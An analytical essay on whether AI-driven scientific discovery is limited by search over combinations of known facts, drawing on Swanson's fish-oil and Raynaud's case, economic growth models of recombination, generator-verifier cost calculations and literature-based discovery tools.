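# Search over combinations of known facts as a bottleneck on superhuman research

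## What it would mean for discovery to be limited by search

Some scientific discoveries need no new observation. The facts that imply them are already published, often in the journals of two specialties whose researchers do not read each other's work, but nobody has put them together. Language models, AI systems that learn from very large bodies of text, hold facts from more specialties than any one scientist can follow, so they seem well suited to making such discoveries. How much they can discover this way depends on what limits discovery. If the limit is search, the work of going through combinations of known facts until a good one turns up, then more computation should lead to more discoveries. But computation spent on the existing literature will not help much if the limit is a measurement that no one has made.

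### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The standard example dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers clamp shut. He was not a physician and had run no experiment. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, he began with the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. He then searched for papers on blood factors in general, leaving out those that mentioned Raynaud's in the title, and learned that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* lists another link, platelet aggregation (the clumping of the cells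 that form clots), which, like viscosity, tends to be high in Raynaud's patients and is lowered by eicosapentaenoic acid (EPA), a fatty acid in fish oil.

*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes the general pattern. Papers in one literature report that A (fish oil) changes B (properties of the blood), and papers in another report that B affects C (Raynaud's). If no paper in either literature cites the other, and no third paper cites both, then quite possibly nobody has connected A to C, at least in print.

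The pattern doesn't prove that A helps C, because A can push B in the right direction and still have no effect on C, or do harm by another route. When Swanson and Smalheiser looked at the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease, there was already some clinical and epidemiological evidence that the drug protected people, but one of the indirect links they found suggested that it could make patients' cognition worse. They claim only that an A–C link "may be worth investigating".

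Researchers soon investigated fish oil. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo in a double-blind trial. The fish-oil group took twelve capsules a day, containing 3.96 grams of EPA and 2.64 grams of a related fatty acid, for twelve weeks. Everyone then took olive oil for five weeks. The researchers measured blood flow in the fingers in room air and in water baths as cold as 10 °C, and timed how long the flow took to stop.

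In the fish-oil group, the median time to an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks. The gain was largest in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease. At the start, the researchers could trigger attacks in eleven primary patients on fish oil and nine on olive oil. At the six- or twelve-week visit, they could no longer do so in five of the eleven and one of the nine (p = 0.05). Patients with the secondary form did not benefit.

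That trial is weak evidence for a discovery, because its main comparison includes only twenty people and the result is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, a patient guide from the health system PeaceHealth, describes the same trial and gives fish oil two stars out of three, its grade for contradictory, insufficient or preliminary evidence.

It is also unclear whether Swanson's paper influenced the trial. The trial's abstract gives a different motive, the known effect of these fatty acids on how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. The Albany group first reported its findings in April 1988, and Swanson (1989) counted them as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, a letter to an information-science journal. This was fair, since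 he had published his inference first and the trial agreed with it. But if the Albany group found the connection independently, it was less well hidden than it looked.

### The parts of a search

Fish oil for Raynaud's is a *combination*, which joins two or more known facts, methods or objects to yield a claim that none of them states alone. It was also a *candidate*, a combination proposed for checking. Whatever proposes candidates is the *generator*. In 1986 the generator was Swanson with a bibliographic database. He and Smalheiser later moved part of the work to a program called Arrowsmith. Given a disease, Arrowsmith lists substances that might be worth investigating. Given a disease and a substance, it compares the titles of papers on each, removes about 5,000 uninformative words, and lists the words the two sets share for a person to review.

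The *verifier* accepts or rejects candidates. Here it was the trial, but it can also be a proof checker, a laboratory assay, an expert or a second model. A claim of success means little unless the reader knows which verifier was used, because an expert who finds a link plausible has tested something quite different from a team that measures blood flow in fingers. Verifiers also make mistakes, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of bad candidates that a verifier accepts.

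The *hit rate* is the share of candidates tried that pass a stated check. Its *denominator* is the full number tried, including failures. Many accounts of discovery don't give this total. By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had written up seven cases, and other researchers had since corroborated several. The strongest was a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine, for which more than twelve groups had reported supporting results. These cases don't give a hit rate, because seven is the number they chose to publish, and their account doesn't include a count of the links they considered and dropped.

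Swanson later tried to set a baseline in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011). He counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in the index of the medical literature, which makes over 300 million possible pairs. He took 846 pairs, drawn largely at random, and searched the literature from 1965 to 1987 for papers on each. For 789 of them he found nothing. Of the remaining 57, 36 had five papers or fewer, and nine of those had papers that other researchers had barely cited. Four of the nine involved migraine or magnesium, which he had added by hand as a known case. Poor health kept him from finishing the work, and nobody tested whether the neglected links were true. The fish oil case had such a test but no count of the pairs considered.

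Nobody can run trials on 300 million pairs, and Swanson never searched blindly. *Prior knowledge* is whatever steers a search before testing: theory, databases, a model's training data, an expert's sense of what is likely. Swanson's in 1986 was a hunch that blood factors mattered. A cruder prior would have served him badly. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked implied links to Raynaud's by the number of shared intermediate terms, fish oil came 1,025th.

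### Patel's question

Language models brought the subject back. Dwarkesh Patel raised it with Dario Amodei in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 episode of his podcast. Patel said the models had memorised nearly all human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". A moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much, he said, would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that this pointed to a cure. Like Swanson's, Patel's imagined cure comes from linking two things from different places through a shared middle term.

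Amodei said he wasn't sure. He thought models already drew the kind of connections an ordinary person draws, and he agreed that there had been no big discoveries. His main explanation, in the terms above, was a weak generator. He thought the models knew enough but were not yet good enough at putting what they knew together, and he expected scaling (training larger models on more data and computation) to change that. He expected biology to come early because discovery there depends on knowing a great many things, whereas physics depends more on thinking until one arrives at a formula. He thought the models were "just on the cusp". But when he restated the puzzle, that models know far more than people and ought to have an advantage already, he conceded, "I don't really have an answer to that."

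In 2023, the economist Alex Tabarrok answered the question with a quip, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He was less sure by February 2025, when he returned to it in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, and passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

Noah Carl, writing in the magazine Aporia in 2025, recounts the many replies Patel got on Twitter. The most popular came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT, who suspected that training a model to predict the next word of human text may not favour the algorithms behind higher cognition. Most people who replied accepted Patel's premise. Carl had objected to it, citing a study in which AI produced 35 of the 40 best ideas for new products and business students produced the other five. He later decided that his objection missed the point, since Patel was asking about science.

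All of this came before 2026, when AI systems began to solve long-open mathematical problems in large numbers. The premise that models have made no new connections between known facts is no longer true, but it is still unclear what had stopped them and whether the same obstacle remains outside mathematics.

### Four things that could be in the way

Working scientists probably assume by default that discovery is limited by missing facts. On this view, new knowledge comes from the laboratory and the clinic, and the literature can only record what was found there. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, quotes Swanson's complaint that the reward system of science and its ethos "recognize only the physical world as a source of new knowledge". Bekhuis adds that some biologists consider the phrase "theoretical biology" a contradiction in terms.

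If discovery is limited by missing facts, a search of the literature as it stood the year before a discovery should usually fail, because some ingredient was not there yet. Extra computation should soon stop helping, and successful searches should cluster after new instruments and data sets appear. These signs can be hard to interpret, as the migraine case shows. In 1973 a physician named Vosgerau reported that injections of magnesium glutamate had stopped migraine attacks in ten patients. Only two articles cited him over the next fifteen years. Swanson guessed that too little was known in 1973 about how magnesium could act on migraine, which would make this a case of missing facts. But after he published eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine in 1988, about 57 articles in ten years cited Vosgerau or either of two other neglected reports, and all but two of those articles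 also cited Swanson. This looks more like a failure to search for a fact that had already been published.

Swanson and Smalheiser hold the second position, that the facts exist but the search is too large. They argue that as science grows, researchers split into more specialties of roughly constant size, because one person can read only so much. The number of possible links between specialties then grows much faster than the literature, producing what they call a "combinatorial explosion" of connections that no one intended or noticed. A million findings make about 500 billion pairs. Chains can also be longer than A–B–C. Small and Garfield (1989), replying to Swanson in a letter, suggested that fish oil and Raynaud's might be three steps apart (fish oil changes one property of the blood, that property changes a second, and the second affects Raynaud's), and pointed out that every added step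 multiplies the possible hypotheses. They thought this variety might be good if computers could handle it. The essayist Gwern Branwen's proposal that language models should "day-dream" over pairs of facts also treats the number of possible combinations as the obstacle.

If search is the limit, the number of hits should keep rising as a generator tries more candidates. The rise could be slow. *Log-linear scaling*, where success goes up by a fixed number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, would be consistent with this limit. Better prior knowledge should raise the hit rate sharply, because the searcher would not have to check the thousand candidates ranked above fish oil. The discoveries should also be combinations of old facts. If a finding rests on papers from twenty years ago and passes its check at the first attempt, somebody could have made it twenty years ago.

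Perhaps, though, good candidates are plentiful and the difficulty is telling them from bad ones. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a RAND commentary, says it is not terribly difficult to get a correct new result by joining well-known facts in a simple logical chain. The hard part is finding one that is interesting and important, and researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. Bekhuis describes the same problem for people who build hypothesis-generating programs. Without agreed criteria, a program's output has to wait until an experimenter happens to find it interesting. The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model on a related idea, that the capacity to work through new combinations runs out long before the combinations do.

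Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is good, and a verifier accepts every good candidate and wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. Out of a million candidates, it will accept 100 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones, so someone still has to go through a list that is 99% bad. Generating ten times as many candidates of the same quality makes the list ten times as long. So if verification is the limit, using more computation to generate candidates should produce longer lists but hardly any more discoveries, while a verifier with fewer false positives should help a great deal. Progress should also come earlier in fields where candidates are easier to check, such as mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, than in medicine, where a trial takes months or years.

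The last position is that the important steps in discovery are not combinations of known facts. *The Einstein AI model* (2025), an essay by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that Copernicus had to go against everything his age had taught him, and that special relativity began with an axiom that defied common sense, the constant speed of light. Wolf accepts Patel's observation that models have not connected unrelated facts into new knowledge, and attributes this to "manifold filling", or closing gaps between things people already know. He argues that because developers train and test models on questions with known answers, the models resemble excellent students who do not ask whether the textbook is wrong. Wolf grants that AI may soon write more elegant proofs than the best mathematicians, but says this would not change his mind. He regards even move 37, the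 celebrated surprise move by the Go program AlphaGo in a 2016 match, as a top student's answer to a question posed by the rules of Go. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that inventing a game like Go is the bigger challenge.

Wolf's own examples show how hard it is to separate combining known facts from other kinds of discovery. He considers the step from CRISPR as a bacterial immune system to CRISPR as a gene-editing tool a paradigm shift, but one could also describe it as joining a known mechanism to a known need. For mathematics, he suggests discovering connections between unrelated fields that become the basis for a new field, which is Swanson's pattern on a larger scale.

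If new concepts are the binding limit, AI systems should do well on problems people have already stated but pose few new ones that other researchers take up. Larger budgets should produce more answers in the existing vocabulary but no new vocabulary. Wolf proposes taking a recent discovery that a model has not seen and testing whether the model starts asking the right questions. He admits that this is difficult, because developers train most models on nearly everything humans have written. A model may therefore have seen all or most of the answer in its training data, a problem called *contamination*, and the test would then not distinguish invention from memory.

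## Mathematical models of searching combinations

In the 1990s, economists were already counting combinations of ideas to explain long-run growth. If people make new ideas by combining old ones, the number of possible new ideas grows far faster than the number of existing ones. Yet rich economies grow by only a few per cent a year, so something must limit discovery. The models differ mainly in what that limit is.

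### Pairs and recipes

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs. Each time the stock grows, the only untried pairs are those that include at least one new idea. In the simplest form of the model, a fixed share of these pairs turns into usable ideas, which join the stock and form new pairs.

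Growth then becomes explosive. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas, ten more are added, and 1% of new pairs yield another idea. The ten additions form 10,045 new pairs, which yield about 100 ideas. Those 100 form about 106,000 new pairs, which yield about 1,060 ideas and nearly double the stock. The next round multiplies the stock by about nine.

Weitzman avoids the explosion by assuming that each pair needs money and labour before it becomes useful. These resources grow only as fast as the economy, so there are soon more promising pairs than anyone can process. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by the capacity to process potential ideas into usable form than by the capacity to generate them. Processing includes developing products as well as checking claims, so his limit is somewhat broader than verification.

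In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) found it a little disappointing that once ideas are plentiful enough, their number no longer affects the growth rate. He made combinations matter again by asking how good the best one is. His model has a cookbook containing every recipe that N ingredients allow. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so there are 2^N recipes. The value of each is an independent random draw, and the economy uses only the best. Most of the others may well be worthless, and Jones repeats a remark by the economist George Akerlof that most combinations must be "like chicken ice cream".

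Let K be the number of recipes tried, Z the value of the best one, and P(x) the chance that a single recipe beats the value x. Jones proves that as K grows, the distribution of K × P(Z) approaches a fixed distribution with mean one. The best of a million recipes is therefore roughly as good as a one-in-a-million recipe.

The benefit of more searching therefore depends on how quickly P falls. Jones is interested in thin-tailed distributions, in which very good outcomes become rare very fast. For example, if P(x) = e^(−x), each extra unit of value makes an outcome about 2.7 times as rare. Z is then about the natural logarithm of K, which is 6.9 for a thousand recipes, 13.8 for a million and 20.7 for a billion, so every thousandfold increase in the number of recipes searched adds about 6.9.

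With returns like these, percentage gains shrink over time even if the number of tries grows exponentially. But N ingredients can be combined in 2^N ways, and when N grows exponentially, 2^N grows much faster than exponentially. The value of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of 2^N, which is proportional to N, so if researchers add 2% more ingredients a year, that value also rises by 2% a year.

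Predicted growth depends on the upper tail of the distribution of recipe values, and nobody knows which tail real ideas have. If recipe values follow a normal distribution, the best recipe improves at half the growth rate of the number of ingredients. With a lognormal distribution, whose best outcomes are less rare, growth accelerates without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, even 2^N recipes bring only a constant gain each year, so the percentage growth rate declines.

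Jones offers some indirect evidence. An earlier model by Samuel Kortum has a fat tail, so each new idea is a large improvement and a constant flow of them is enough to sustain growth. US inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fitted that model. In Jones's version the improvements are small, so the flow has to rise, and patents and academic papers have risen sharply since 1985. I don't put much weight on this, because changes in patent law or academic careers could also have increased patents and papers without any change in the supply of good ideas.

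Jones's result also depends on an unusual assumption about how much effort search takes. Researchers in his model spend effort on ingredients, and once they have evaluated an ingredient, they know the value of every recipe that contains it. Fifty ingredients make about 10^15 recipes, and evaluating one more ingredient doubles that number. The effort per recipe therefore falls almost to zero, whereas in Weitzman's model every combination takes effort to evaluate. Jones also draws the value of each recipe independently, so knowing that one recipe works doesn't help researchers predict whether similar ones will, and prior knowledge plays no part in the search.

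### Ranking candidates before testing them

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) accounts for prior knowledge by modelling AI as a tool that predicts which combinations are worth trying. Of the A pieces of knowledge in the world, one researcher can reach A^φ, where φ lies between 0 and 1. That researcher can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations and makes c × (Z^θ − 1)/θ discoveries per period, where c is a constant and θ, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the researcher can search. At θ = 1, discoveries grow in proportion to the number of combinations. As θ approaches 0, the formula approaches c × ln Z, so even a huge increase in the number of combinations adds few discoveries. This case describes a researcher who starts from a known success and varies one element at a time.

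A small increase in θ adds far more discoveries when the stock of knowledge, A, is large. For example, if φ = 0.5, c = 1 and A = 100, a researcher can reach ten pieces of knowledge and form 1,024 combinations. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 then increases discoveries from 6.9 to 10. If A is instead 10,000, the researcher can reach 100 pieces and form about 10^30 combinations, and the same change in θ increases discoveries from 69 to 10,230.

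AI can raise φ, the researcher's access to what others know, through better literature search, and θ through better prediction tools. One such tool is Atomwise, a deep-learning system that predicts which molecules might make safe and effective drugs. Raising φ permanently increases the steady growth rate, λn/(1 − φ), where n is population growth and λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. With n = 1% and λ = 1, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. Raising θ brings a burst of discoveries, after which growth returns to its old rate.

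The burst ends only because Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls towards zero as knowledge accumulates. They argue that complexity eventually overwhelms any search tool. If θ stayed at any positive value, however small, the growth rate would eventually rise without bound, and they say that avoiding this is part of the assumption's appeal. Because they assume how θ changes and have no measurement of it, the model can't settle whether better search keeps helping.

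The model also applies to teams. Two researchers who each know ten different things have 1,024 combinations apiece, but together they have about a million. Merging them exactly doubles their discoveries if θ is zero and more than doubles them if θ is positive. A language model that has read the papers of every specialty is in some ways a very large team with no trouble communicating, which is a reason to expect many discoveries from it, provided it can search what it knows.

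The same economists later modelled what they call prioritised search, in which a prediction tool ranks the candidates so that scientists can test the most promising ones first. In *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, March 2026), they consider more broadly which parts of research AI helps with. They divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them, and regard most of this as search through large spaces of combinations. They think AI has helped most with design so far, and their leading example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape into which a protein folds. They see less help with finding good questions. They also see more help in biology, which is rich in data, than in physics, where there are few anomalies to learn from.

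In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the growth of knowledge equals ω × A × S, where A is existing knowledge, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. Productivity is the product of four terms, one for each stage of research. Agrawal and colleagues stress that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process, but multiplying the terms captures this only weakly. If AI makes design ten times as productive, ω rises tenfold, however slow testing is. If each stage instead takes a quarter of a project's time, even instantaneous design would shorten the project by only a quarter and raise output by a third. They cite a similar recent calculation by Jones, in which automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%.

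They also assume that human scientists keep a role. They expect judgement, especially where data are sparse, to stay hard for AI over a horizon of about ten years, though they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire it.

### How far apart the combined ideas are

The link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome joined two literatures that did not cite each other. Distant ideas like these are harder to combine than neighbouring ones, but the combinations may be more valuable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how far apart a firm's chosen ideas will be when AI does part of the research.

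In the March 2026 version, the chance that a combination works falls with the distance d between its ideas, as e^(−βd/λ), where β sets how quickly the chance falls and λ is the power of AI in research. A combination that works has a payoff of d^η, with η between 0 and 1. A firm maximizes its expected payoff by choosing d = ηλ/β, so the distance it attempts is proportional to λ.

In the paper's model, λ equals s^κ × (1 − s)^(1 − κ), multiplied by a term that rises with the productivity of the AI. Here s is the share of research tasks that AI does, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the value of s at which λ peaks. λ goes to zero as s approaches 1, which is the basis for the paper's claim that under full automation firms would combine only ideas at no distance from each other and knowledge would stop growing.

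The claim follows from the formula alone. With κ = 0.7 and the productivity term set to 1, λ is 0.54 when the share of tasks done by AI, s, is 70%, 0.47 at 90%, 0.25 at 99% and 0.13 at 99.9%. Making the AI a thousand times as productive only delays the fall. The factor (1 − s) represents two reasonable worries: AI may steer research towards well-studied fields with plenty of data, and firms that use the same tools may get the same suggestions. But neither worry implies that AI becomes useless when it does all the tasks. λ also goes to zero as s approaches zero, which implies that people working without AI would not combine distant ideas, though Swanson did so in 1986.

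Bazzichi and colleagues dropped the result in a revision dated 31 October 2026. In the new version the chosen distance is always positive. In the baseline simulation it rises until AI does about 80% of the tasks and then falls. It seems to fall because a distant combination opens up new paths that rivals use to overtake the firm that opened them, which ends its monopoly sooner. When Bazzichi and colleagues made the number of new openings independent of distance, the fall disappeared. A laboratory that doesn't depend on monopoly profits would have less reason to avoid distant combinations.

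The two versions also give different results for cheaper AI. In both, a falling price draws more firms into research, monopolies get shorter, and firms attempt shorter distances. This slows the growth of knowledge in the March version, but in the October version it speeds growth up because firms innovate more often. The model is useful for exploring assumptions, but its conclusions changed too much in seven months for it to be suitable for forecasting.

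A study of US firms' patents from 2005 to 2023 offers some evidence on the rising part of the curve. According to a research summary from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, the study found that AI let inventors combine technical fields once considered incompatible. Firms in those years were nowhere near full automation, so their patents can't show what happens at full automation.

### What it costs to try every pair

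Some of these models include a penalty for each candidate, but none of them estimates how large it would be in practice. Branwen's *LLM Daydreaming* at least raises the question. It proposes that a language model run a "day-dreaming loop" when idle. A program draws two facts at random from a store. A model then looks for a deep and non-obvious link between them, and a critic, also a model, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good links go back into the store, where later rounds can combine them with other facts. Branwen considers pairs enough because, if any two members of a useful trio make a link worth keeping, the loop can add the third later.

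The loop relies on results being easier to judge than to produce, as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one. Branwen isn't sure that the critic is enough, and wonders whether results need outside review before they enter the store, because the search is "dangerously self-adversarial". A generator that runs for long enough will find results that the critic wrongly rates highly. Others have since tried to build versions of the loop.

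Almost no pairs yield a useful idea, and Branwen calls the expense of searching them the "daydreaming tax". Based on the human brain, he guesses at most 20 units of daydreaming for each unit of ordinary work, but he also suggests that a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task as the bare model. He doubts that many users would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight. He expects developers to pay, and to use the results as training data for small, cheap models that competitors can't easily copy.

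Neither of his numbers comes from counting pairs, and counting them gives a very different cost. A hypothetical store of 10 million facts contains about 50 trillion pairs (5 × 10^13). If generating a link for a pair and having a model judge it costs one cent, going through them all costs $500 billion. A user who buys $100 of ordinary answers and pays a twentyfold tax gets $2,000 of daydreaming, which covers 200,000 pairs, or one in 250 million.

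Prior knowledge can reduce this cost. If a cheap filter, such as a rule that two facts must share a middle term, keeps only 50 million pairs, the cost drops to $500,000. Suppose that 50 of those pairs are good, and that the verifier accepts 90% of good pairs and 1% of bad ones. It will then accept 45 good pairs and about 500,000 bad ones.

If a follow-up test costs $1,000 and is always right, finding the 45 good candidates by testing everything on the list costs about $500 million, or $11.1 million each. That total is a thousand times what the search cost. The table shows the effect of various improvements.

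| Change to the search | Bad candidates accepted | Good candidates accepted | Total cost | Cost per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 45 | $500.5 million | $11.1 million |
| Generating and judging cost a tenth as much | 500,000 | 45 | $500.1 million | $11.1 million |
| Filter keeps 5 million pairs, including the same 50 good ones | 50,000 | 45 | $50.1 million | $1.1 million |
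| Verifier passes 0.1% of bad candidates | 50,000 | 45 | $50.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Extra $10 check, with the same error rates as the verifier | 5,000 | 40 | $10.5 million | $260,000 |
| Verifier passes one bad candidate in a million | 50 | 45 | $595,000 | $13,200 |

Cheaper computation saves little, because almost all the money is spent on follow-up tests. Adding a filter that cuts the number of bad candidates reaching the verifier tenfold saves about as much as cutting the verifier's false-positive rate tenfold, because the number of bad candidates sent for testing is the product of the two. The filter costs little compared with what it saves, but only if it makes different mistakes from the verifier. If both are language models trained on the same text and both accept the same plausible but wrong candidates, the verifier will pass most of the bad candidates that the filter passed.

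The table leaves out the good pairs that the filter discards. If the 50 trillion pairs contain 5,000 good ones and the filter keeps 50 of them, the search loses 99% of the discoveries before it starts. Branwen suspects that the most far-flung connections may be the important ones, in which case no filter can shorten the search much without losing them. Fish oil came 1,025th in one ranking of links to Raynaud's, so only a generous filter would have kept it.

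The last row of the table is close to reality in mathematics. Lean, a computer language and proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so its false-positive rate is practically zero. It also accepts every correct proof written in its language. If the 50 million candidates were proofs at a cent each, Lean would identify all 50 good ones without follow-up tests, and each good proof would cost $10,000.

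A serious attempt at a hard proof costs more than a cent, though. At $10 an attempt, the same 50 million attempts cost $500 million, and each success costs $10 million, nearly as much as in the first row. A perfect verifier removes the cost of checking candidates but not the cost of generating them, so whether the search is affordable still depends on the generator's hit rate. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving, or whether its formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

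### When discoveries train the generator

The search in this example runs once, with a generator that never changes. AI developers often also train the model on the candidates that passed. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses this practice as a loop in which a model generates candidates, a verifier filters them, the accepted ones accumulate in a store, and developers retrain the model on the store. The paper represents a generator as a list of probabilities, one for each candidate it might propose, good or bad, and retraining changes these probabilities.

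The loop will provably find everything there is to find in a finite domain if the store never loses a discovery, every undiscovered item keeps turning up often enough, and the verifier accepts good candidates with at least some minimum probability and never accepts bad ones. The theorem sets no time limit, and an item with a tiny probability may take impractically long to appear.

The condition about undiscovered items can easily fail, because retraining makes the generator more likely to propose items that have already been accepted. If nothing counteracts this, the probability of proposing an accepted item, relative to that of an undiscovered one, grows by a factor of at least e^(ηΔ) every round. Here η is the strength of the retraining, and Δ is the minimum amount by which the accepted item's training score exceeds the undiscovered item's. Avestimehr and colleagues show that the undiscovered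 item may then never appear, even though the generator could have proposed it at the start.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals a round, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a particular good idea. In the first round, the idea appears 0.1 times on average. If retraining cuts its probability by 40% after each round, the expected number of appearances over all rounds is only 0.25, and there is a 78% chance that the idea never appears. If the probability stayed constant, the idea would take about ten rounds to appear on average.

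The proposed remedy is an anchor that also pulls the generator, at each update, back towards a fixed base distribution, which could be the original pretrained model or a replay of the original data. This keeps the probability of any candidate above a fixed fraction of its probability in the base. A stronger anchor relative to η makes that fraction larger, up to a ceiling that depends on how far the generator was from the base at the start. The danger of lock-in also depends on Δ. If learning from one accepted proof raised the chance of finding related, undiscovered ones just as much, there would be no persistent gap and no lock-in. How far real training generalises in this way is an empirical question that the model doesn't address.

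False positives cause a different problem, which Avestimehr and colleagues call the contamination trap. When good new candidates are rare, the ratio of bad to good among newly accepted candidates is about δU/(rM). Here δ is the false-positive rate, U is the share of proposals that are bad, r is the chance that the verifier accepts a good one, and M is the share that are good and new. The invented search above had δ = 0.01, U close to 1, r = 0.9 and M of one in a million, which gives about 11,000 bad candidates for each good one, as before. For at least half of the newly accepted candidates to be good, the verifier could accept no more than 9 of every 10 million bad candidates.

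This problem gets worse as the search succeeds. After the search has found 45 of the 50 good pairs, only five are left. If the generator keeps drawing from the same pool, M and the tolerable false-positive rate both fall to a tenth of what they were, so the verifier has to be more accurate as good candidates become rarer. Retraining can then compound the error, because a bad candidate in the store trains the generator to propose more like it. Anchoring limits this effect but doesn't remove the bad candidates already in the store. In the model nothing leaves the store, so at the prices in the table, a laboratory that ran follow-up tests and deleted the failures would be better off.

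Avestimehr and colleagues also derive how many candidates a system must generate to make a given number of distinct discoveries when the verifier reliably accepts good candidates. They assume that some good candidates are much more likely to turn up than others, with the probability of the j-th most likely one proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1. After S good draws, the generator has probably found those whose probability exceeds about 1/S, which are roughly the first S^(1/α), and the other draws were repeats. Making D distinct discoveries therefore takes on the order of D^α candidates.

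With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries cost a hundred times as much, and the hundredth discovery costs about ten times as much as the tenth. A tenfold increase in spending multiplies discoveries by 4.6 if α is 1.5, by 3.2 if α is 2 and by 2.2 if α is 3. Returns diminish more slowly than under log-linear scaling, where each tenfold increase in spending adds only a fixed amount. Curves of success against spending, which researchers have measured for theorem proving, can help distinguish the two scaling laws.

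The law holds only if the share of proposals that are good, counting repeats, doesn't shrink to zero and the search is still far from exhausting its domain. It counts the effort of generating candidates but not the effort of checking them, which was nearly all of the work in the invented example. α describes how strongly a particular system concentrates on the candidates it is most likely to propose, so it isn't a fixed property of a scientific field. A better prior could change α, while more computation only moves a system further along the same curve. Avestimehr and colleagues don't estimate α for any real system.

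The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, can help measure how close a system is to running out of new material. It uses the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. The estimate can show that a generator has started to repeat itself, but not whether the new material is any good, since 1,000 different pieces of nonsense would get the highest possible score.

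Avestimehr and colleagues model human help with the search as three multipliers: people can guide the generator towards better candidates, accept good ones that the verifier would have missed, and propose candidates of their own. If an expert's guidance raised the share of good new proposals from one in a million to one in 100,000, and expert review doubled the chance of accepting them, the system would make 20 times as many discoveries from the same number of proposals.

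Human guidance can also lead the search to candidates that computation alone can't reach. If retraining never adds to the candidates that the generator might propose, the loop can only find those that were possible at the start. A modern language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is where a candidate becomes too unlikely to appear within the budget. A person can move that limit by suggesting somewhere else to look. The mathematical model doesn't cover new measurements or changes in the concepts themselves, because it treats every discovery as an item already in a fixed space.

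## Connections found in the published literature

Mathematical models of search take the hit rate as an input. One way to estimate it is to run a search over old papers and count how many of the resulting candidates scientists later wrote about. Researchers do this in *literature-based discovery*, a field that grew out of Swanson's work, in which they analyse papers to find unstated links between published findings.

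### How the programs work

Arrowsmith and similar programs have two modes, which Aamot calls closed and open discovery in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science* (2014). The user names both ends of a possible link in closed discovery but only one in open discovery, so open discovery produces many more candidates.

The earliest programs used co-occurrence, treating two terms as related if they appeared together often enough in titles or abstracts. This method doesn't identify how the terms are related, so a paper that finds no effect of a drug on a disease counts the same as one that finds a cure. Different names for the same thing also cause problems, so many later systems first translate the text into codes from a medical thesaurus, which introduces other errors. One system reproduced Swanson's link between magnesium and migraine partly because its translation tool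 interpreted "mg", for milligram, as magnesium.

Other programs extract semantic predications, which are short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. A program can extract from one sentence that Raynaud's is associated with increased blood viscosity, and from another that EPA, the fatty acid in fish oil, is associated with decreased viscosity. Because these changes are opposite, EPA is a possible treatment. Many such statements form a graph, with concepts as points and relations as lines, and a program can follow chains of several steps through it. *Emerging approaches in literature-based discovery* (Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye, 2017) shows a chain that runs from the sleep hormone melatonin to serotonin through three other concepts.

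Smalheiser, Swanson's collaborator, doubts that the extra precision of explicit statements helps much. In a 2012 critique, he argued that such statements lead to links close to what people already know, whereas people make discoveries through analogy and abstract similarity.

### Too many links

All of these methods return far too many candidates. Most concepts in the medical literature connect to most others within a few steps, because words such as "patient" link nearly everything. One program that Sebastian and colleagues review found 2,124 chains starting from fish oil, of which 14 (0.7%) ended at Raynaud's. Of the 17,848 chains starting from EPA, 172 (1%) did. A user still had to pick out the relevant ones by hand. In a search for links between Parkinson's and Crohn's disease, Kostoff went through 1,226 phrases from the titles of papers that both literatures cite, and judged seven of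 them (0.6%) to be new and meaningful.

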